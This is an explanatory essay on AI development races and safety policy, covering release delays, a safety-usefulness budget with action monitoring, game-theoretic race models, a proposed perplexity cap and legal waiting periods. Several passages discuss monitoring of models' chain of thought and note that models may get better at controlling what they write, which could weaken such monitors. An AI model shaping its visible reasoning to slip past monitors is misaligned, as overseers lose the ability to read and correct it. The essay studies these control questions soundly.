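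AI Futures Notes concedes that delaying a release probably reduces misuse over weeks or months. The author is unsure whether it does so over one to five years, because people also learn what to defend against from gradual public releases. A developer could try to keep its public models permanently behind its internal ones so that defenders always had a head start. That would be expensive, and if the developer ever gave up the policy, the public would face the whole gap in capability at once.

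Public release gives other developers a better tool for building their next models, which speeds up the whole field. The author considers this plausibly the largest drawback. Classifiers that block work on frontier AI, like those on Fable 5, reduce this effect if they are hard to evade.

The post tentatively recommends delaying public release only if the company also slows its development and internal use. That seems right when the main worry is the model's own behavior. When the worry is misuse, delaying release by a few months and giving defenders early access looks worthwhile even if internal use continues. Mythos Preview fits the second case much better, because Anthropic held it back from the public while using it internally.

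The author would have companies release models that can do most AI research themselves to the public before using them for research, which reverses the usual order. Anthropic's rule requires only a 14-day wait, after which the company could use a model to work on its successor even if it never intended to release that model.

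## Will developers bear the cost when rivals do not?

Developers have already made some sacrifices for safety, but most lasted only weeks or a few months. In models of competition, a company gives up less capability for safety when its rivals are close behind, and the leading AI companies are very close to one another. OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed limits that would apply to their rivals as well as themselves.

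### One company's safety budget

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer that will sacrifice only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. It should spend that budget on the measures that remove the most risk for each unit of usefulness lost. These invented numbers show how the choice works, assuming that each measure removes a different part of the risk:

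| Measure | Usefulness given up | Original risk removed | Risk removed per 1% of usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback for flagged requests | 1% | 20% | 20% |
| Monitoring the model's actions | 3% | 30% | 10% |
| Smaller model, longer reasoning | 6% | 24% | 4% |

A budget of 6% covers fallback and monitoring, which together remove half the risk. If employees persuade the developer to raise the budget to 10%, it can add the smaller model and remove 74% of the risk. The developer could also remove 74% on the original budget if researchers cut the smaller model's cost from 6% to 2%.

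Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends looking for savings of this kind. It advises developers to measure the trade-off on tasks close to real use, for example when comparing a design that reasons in readable text with one that does not.

The Redwood Research model fits two kinds of developer. One shares the priorities of people who worry about safety, but it can't delay, perhaps because a rival it distrusts is a year behind. The other cares less about the risks but will make concessions up to some limit, perhaps because valued employees might otherwise quit. In both cases, people who understand the risks choose the safety measures, so the budget goes to the ones that reduce risk the most.

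The model fails, according to its author, when the pressure comes from people with different beliefs or priorities, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. The developer then tries to satisfy those people, possibly with measures that don't remove the most risk. For instance, outsiders can easily see that a company has withheld an AI model but can hardly judge its internal monitoring. A company under public pressure might therefore withhold an AI model when better monitoring would have reduced the risk more cheaply.

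A law that capped the total risk a company may impose would avoid this problem, because the company would look for the cheapest way to stay under the cap. The author thinks such a law is unlikely to work. He expects companies to impose something like a 10% or 20% risk of an AI takeover each year, which regulators would consider insane if they believed it. He would therefore suspect that any official assessment putting the risk below the cap was wrong.

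He also argues that a more powerful developer should spend more on safety, because each further gain in capability is worth less to it. A company far ahead of its rivals has room to slow down. But he expects this effect to be weaker in practice, since advances spread between companies through products, hiring, conversation and hacking.

### A race between two companies

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c (its skill at building AI) and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

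A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e = 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In this invented example, Company A is ahead of Company B by 0.10, and both know it. Each can release a cautious model with s = 0.95 or a more capable, riskier one with s = 0.75. Enmity is 0.5, so each company values the other's success half as much as its own.

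| A's model | B's model | Winner | Chance of disaster | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Cautious | A | 5% | 0.950 | 0.475 |
| Cautious | Riskier | B | 25% | 0.375 | 0.750 |
| Riskier | Cautious | A | 25% | 0.750 | 0.375 |
| Riskier | Riskier | A | 25% | 0.750 | 0.375 |

If both companies are cautious, A wins. B can do better by switching to its riskier model, which gains it 0.20 in the race and puts it ahead. A anticipates this and releases its riskier model too, which gets it 0.75 instead of the 0.375 it would get by staying cautious while B switched. A still wins, but the chance of disaster has risen from 5% to 25%, and both companies are worse off than if they had both been cautious.

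A larger lead removes A's reason to take the risk. If A is ahead by 0.30, its cautious model beats even B's riskier one, because the extra risk gains B only 0.20. The chance of disaster stays at 5%.

Lower enmity can also prevent the race. If enmity is only 0.2, B gets 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 when A wins with its cautious model, slightly more than the 0.75 B would get by winning with its own riskier one. Both companies then stay cautious even though A's lead is small.

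In the original model, teams can choose any level of safety, so they can keep undercutting each other. Suppose A leads by Δ and has chosen safety s. B gets s × (1 − e) if it lets A win. If it cuts its own safety just enough to overtake, it gets s − Δ. Overtaking stops being worthwhile when A's safety has fallen to

s = Δ / e.

With enmity at 0.5, the size of the lead has a large effect:

| A's lead | A's level of safety | Chance of disaster |
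|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 0.50 or more | 1.00 | 0% |

These chances are far too precise to apply to real companies. The model has one race with one winner, whereas AI companies release new systems every few weeks, and one that falls behind can catch up. Losing therefore hurts a company less than it does in the model, which should weaken the pressure to take risks. If AI begins to speed up its own development, though, an early lead could become permanent, and real competition would look more like the model.

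Some experimental evidence supports the idea that companies that are behind in a race are the ones tempted to take risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports this effect, but the race was short and stylised. The experimenters also studied mainly risks to the players themselves, so they did not test how people behave when others would share the harm.

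### What later models add

Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, because teams that know they are close cut safety to get ahead. When two teams are as hostile to each other as the model allows, and capability can vary as much as safety, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows its own or its rival's capability and 67% if both teams know both.

In *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Andrew Park partly disagree with Armstrong and colleagues. They conclude that making everyone's capabilities public is safer than letting each side know only its own, unless even a small lead is almost certain to decide the race. A competitor that overestimates its rival may take unnecessary risks, and one that learns it is far behind may drop out. Armstrong and colleagues had also found some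 cases where public information is safer, but they gave more weight to its dangers.

This matters for AI companies that publish measurements of their progress. A company might learn from a published figure that its rivals are further behind than it had feared, or that they are about to overtake it.

Trager and other colleagues also developed a model in which cheaper safety may not help. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes how companies may respond to a safety breakthrough by building more capable and riskier systems, as a driver with better brakes might drive faster. Competition can therefore cancel the whole safety benefit. In the earlier example, the developer that could now accept a smaller model might instead keep the larger one and treat the saving as a competitive gain.

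Anthropic released Fable 5 once it had classifiers it trusted, which may be an example. Customers got a more capable model, but nobody can say whether overall risk fell.

Companies that already push performance as far as they can are an exception. They can't convert a safety improvement into more performance, so the improvement reduces risk. Safety research may therefore help most with the companies that care least about safety, if they use it.

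*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which companies race no matter how large the potential catastrophe is. A company that holds back still suffers if a rival causes the catastrophe, so holding back gives it little protection.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful result for two companies that can watch each other. Each wants to stop if the other does too, as long as the risk is high enough compared with the profit from going further. If the risk is low, each keeps going whatever the other does. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

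Slow detection and distrust can each prevent such companies from stopping. If a company takes a long time to notice that its rival has stopped, neither gains much by stopping first. When each company thinks the other may never stop, both keep racing until disaster. At middling levels of trust, faster detection can even discourage stopping, because each company may prefer to wait until it has seen the other stop.

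*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares a race between companies with a common rule on how much computing power goes to capability research. In the main scenario, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming for machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under the rule, they would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%.

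Gan assumed the 18 months and the 75%, taking both from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the model is not evidence that a race would be that fast or that dangerous. Gan used it to estimate the effects of changing the rules. In the model, if one company alone adopted the slower pace, its rivals would slow only partly, and the industry would get only part of the reduction in risk. Gan also tried requiring every company to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, five times the starting share, without limiting its speed, and the probability of catastrophe fell only to 54%.

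### How close the rivals are

With leading US companies only a few months apart, Amodei called Anthropic's six-week postponement "very substantial". He also wrote that these companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese companies, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If the nearest US rival is three months behind, six weeks uses up nearly half the lead. If a Chinese rival is six to twelve months behind, it uses up between an eighth and a quarter.

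Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, also limit how long a developer can usefully hold back its best model. If they trail the best models by four months, a six-week delay uses up about a third of that gap. After more than four months, anyone could download a comparable model. That would remove much of the safety benefit, since open-weight models run without the original developer's classifiers.

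These gaps put most companies in the worked example's dangerous range, where the lead is smaller than the advantage a rival could gain by taking more risk. Anthropic changed its written policy in the direction the example predicts. In February 2026 the company rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, and removed a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new version Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

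A conditional pledge is easier to defend than it may seem, because the world could be less safe if a careful company stops and a careless one takes the lead. But each company can make the same argument about the others, and if they all do, none will stop.

Later in the year, Anthropic was more cautious than a policy like this requires. It paused some training in the summer, then postponed its next frontier model, although no rival had promised to do the same. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. The simple race model doesn't explain why a company would delay in that situation. Its managers may want to avoid a disaster for reasons other than the company's own losses, or they may think the delay will hurt the company less than a serious incident would.

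### Investors, recruits and reputation

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Scripps News reports that the company's value reached $2 trillion on the first day and later settled at around $1.3 trillion. That fall of about a third shows how much money now depends on expectations about the company's growth. It is poor evidence that investors punish caution, because investors were selling AI shares more widely at the time.

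Anthropic warned those investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue, according to Tech Trenches. Amodei wrote in November that holding models back had led to "costly delays". Anthropic also said in the prospectus that his September call to slow the industry down did not describe the company's own schedule for developing or releasing models, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic may have included that statement to avoid being sued for a broken promise, but it also leaves the company free to speed up again.

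Caution can also bring commercial benefits. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei as writing that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and after a few have done so, those companies usually become much more interested in the same practice. Customers sometimes have a similar effect.

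If this is right, a company that pays for a safety measure recovers some of the cost by attracting better staff, and may prompt its rivals to pay for it too. OpenAI did match Anthropic's September commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company. However, Mowshowitz points out that people applying to Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices. Amodei also has an interest in presenting safety as good for business, and he gives no figures for what it has earned.

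The recruiting argument works best for measures that are visible and require fairly little sacrifice. A researcher may prefer a company with good evaluators but still leave if it falls a year behind. Even Amodei says Anthropic has at times given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead to do what it thought right, so he does not claim that caution always benefits the company.

### A common limit on perplexity

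On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits for their models, partly in terms of perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives probability p to each token that actually comes next, its log-perplexity is the average of −ln p over all the tokens in a test set:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n.

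A lower number means better prediction. At 0.91, a model typically gives the right token a probability of about 40% (e^−0.91), and at 0.69 about 50%, provided that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures, which the company measures on parts of its own code that it keeps out of training. The Free Press Journal lists what OpenAI saw at each level:

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI observed or expects |
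|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive use of a chain of thought |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to long-standing mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further major abilities, not yet known |

Pachocki worries that AI will discover better ways to pretrain models, perhaps as soon as 2027, and that progress could then outpace the ability to monitor them. He wants developers to stop at an agreed level until they reach a concrete milestone. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) quotes his example of such a milestone, a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. Once they reach the milestone, developers could agree on a new limit and milestone.

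Training computation is easier to measure than perplexity, but a limit on it would miss the gains developers keep making by getting better models from the same amount of computation. A limit on perplexity would cover any of those gains that improved the model's predictions.

Pachocki lists several weaknesses himself. Each company trains on different data and tests on different text, and a model will look better on text that resembles its training data. The companies would have to agree on a test set that no one had trained on, and keep it secret.

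Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, are another problem. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, but one splits it into 250 tokens and the other into 200. If the first has a log-perplexity of 0.80 per token, its total over the passage is 250 × 0.80 = 200. The second has the same total over 200 tokens, so its log-perplexity is 200/200 = 1.00. On OpenAI's scale, 0.80 corresponds to a model with major new abilities and 1.00 to GPT-3.5, although neither model is better than the other.

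Companies could fix this by dividing the total by the length of the text in bytes instead of tokens. Mowshowitz reports that Microsoft has suggested doing so. Microsoft has also published a figure of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to the figure for the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. The two figures are directly comparable because Microsoft used OpenAI's test set and tokenizer, but few other companies could do the same.

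A better score also doesn't always mean a better model. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a model can be more accurate and still have a worse perplexity if it is too confident when wrong. Suppose one model predicts the right token 80% of the time, giving that token a probability of 0.9 when the prediction is right and 0.01 when it is wrong. Its log-perplexity is about 1.01. A second model is right 70% of the time and gives the right token 0.6 when right and 0.3 when wrong. Its log-perplexity is about 0.72, and since lower is better, it would reach the limit first despite being less accurate.

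The largest objection is that perplexity does not capture gains made after pretraining. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in perplexity by OpenAI's figures. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from post-training and reasoning models. A perplexity limit set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would have allowed most of that progress.

Choosing the limit would also be hard. Pachocki concedes that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which level, and OpenAI does not know what to expect between 0.68 and 0.70. A limit of 0.72 might be far stricter than necessary, or not strict enough.

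### Why this would favour longer reasoning

A perplexity limit would restrict pretraining but not how long a model can reason. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* compares pretraining to improving a model's intuition. Larger models usually predict text better, so they would tend to reach the limit sooner. A developer at the limit could still improve its product by letting the model reason for longer.

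The rule would push every company towards the choice behind OpenAI's monitorability tax, but no company would lose customers to a rival that had not made the same choice. Users would wait longer and pay more for difficult answers, whichever company they used. In the two-company example, neither A nor B could use the riskier model, so neither would need to guess what the other would do.

It might also discourage recurrent depth, the design reported in GPT-6 Astra, because the repeated passes would probably improve a model's predictions and so count towards the limit.

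But the limit would not guarantee readable reasoning. A developer at the limit could still save money by training its models to reason briefly, as OpenAI did with Astra. Models might also keep getting better at controlling what they write. This may be one reason Pachocki wants the limits to include measurements besides perplexity. A minimum standard for how well monitors can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning would be a useful addition.

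### A waiting period set by law

In a proposal published on 30 November, Amodei called on Congress to make any company that trains a significantly more capable frontier model wait 60 to 90 days before using it in research to improve future models. Anthropic has a similar but voluntary 14-day rule.

The formula for the 14-day rule gives a rough estimate of the progress lost to a wait. If a new model speeds up capabilities research by 25%, a wait of 60 to 90 days loses 12 to 18 days of progress. If the model doubles the speed of research, the wait loses 30 to 45 days. If a company trains a new frontier model every three months, a 90-day wait would also prevent each model from helping with capabilities research for its immediate successor. The law would then require the company to always do that research, though not its other work, with its less capable second-newest model.

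According to Mathur, the waiting period is one of five principles. Companies would have to assess risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block a release or even internal use. Independent evaluators would have the same kind of access as employees. The law would limit how far AI can develop its own successors and stop companies from training or releasing models past certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match.

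Amodei argues that a law is needed because one company that ignores safety standards could endanger the public even if the rest follow them. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". In Gan's model, a rule achieves much more when it binds every company, which supports Amodei's argument.

Some critics think the rules would be too strong. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who objects that Amodei discusses the alignment of AI at length but not the alignment of the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also thinks that large companies would write the rules to keep others out. Tech Trenches similarly argues that Anthropic, which has just raised money in an $81 billion share offering, can afford testing and delays, while a small company trying to reach the frontier would face the same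 costs with far less money. This objection is weaker against the waiting period itself, which would apply only to companies that had already trained a frontier model.

Others think the principles would be too weak. Mowshowitz supports most of them but expects an unwilling company to find risk reports easy to game. He says evaluators already inside the companies are not getting the full access they were promised, because the companies also want to protect their secrets. A regulator might also struggle to decide whether an experiment counts as safety research, which Anthropic exempts from its own wait, or as capabilities research.

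Anthropic has also sent Congress mixed signals. Tech Trenches describes a draft bill the company was promoting in October, under which only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model. It could do so only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, while Amodei's November essay supports letting states go further than federal law. Anthropic may have thought only a narrow bill could pass, but a lawmaker could reasonably ask which position the company would lobby for.

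### Governments that do not want to slow down

The main obstacle to both proposals is political. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Donald Trump rejected Amodei's September call for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". A law on waiting periods would need his signature or enough votes in Congress to override his veto. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei's November proposal had no bill text or sponsor in Congress.

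Companies could coordinate without a law, but The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Competition law is presumably one obstacle, since it restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

Competition with China makes a US limit harder to defend. Amodei says a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he wants tighter controls on chips and better protection against the theft of models. Alberto quotes China's state-run Global Times, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI development. If a limit slowed US companies while tightening restrictions on China, China would be asked to give something up for little in return.

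Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a different kind of bargain, in which the side that is behind agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. When the prize for winning is large, this bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large. A gap of six to twelve months might or might not fall in that range. Amodei's plan would do the opposite of sharing, by making US discoveries harder for China to obtain.

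### What companies have agreed so far

The broadest agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. It commits them to safety controls and audits but, as Gan notes, it has no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model it therefore does not slow the race, though the audits could still reduce risk in other ways.

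AI leaders agree less on pace than their public statements suggest. Sam Altman said in September that he agreed with Amodei about pacing, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither endorsed the full plan. The only specific commitment in the two replies was Altman's promise to admit outside evaluators, which concerned oversight rather than speed.

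Altman also backed Pachocki's perplexity proposal, but Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) reports that it had not led to a signed agreement either as of 23 November, and that Pachocki had named neither the first limit nor its start date. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that it was unclear who would check that companies had reached the milestone. The Hindustan Times questions whether Anthropic, now answerable to shareholders, and the developers of open-weight models would accept a cap.

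Microsoft's published score is the most concrete response so far, although publishing a score is much easier than agreeing to stop at a given score. Anthropic may have had legal reasons to wait. Mowshowitz explains that the rules on newly listed companies restrict what it can say until 14 December, and that investors could sue over a figure it had left out of its prospectus.

On the day Amodei published his proposal, OpenAI called for limits of its own. According to Tech Trenches, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every other frontier developer to make the same commitment. They did not name a threshold, a date or anyone to enforce it.
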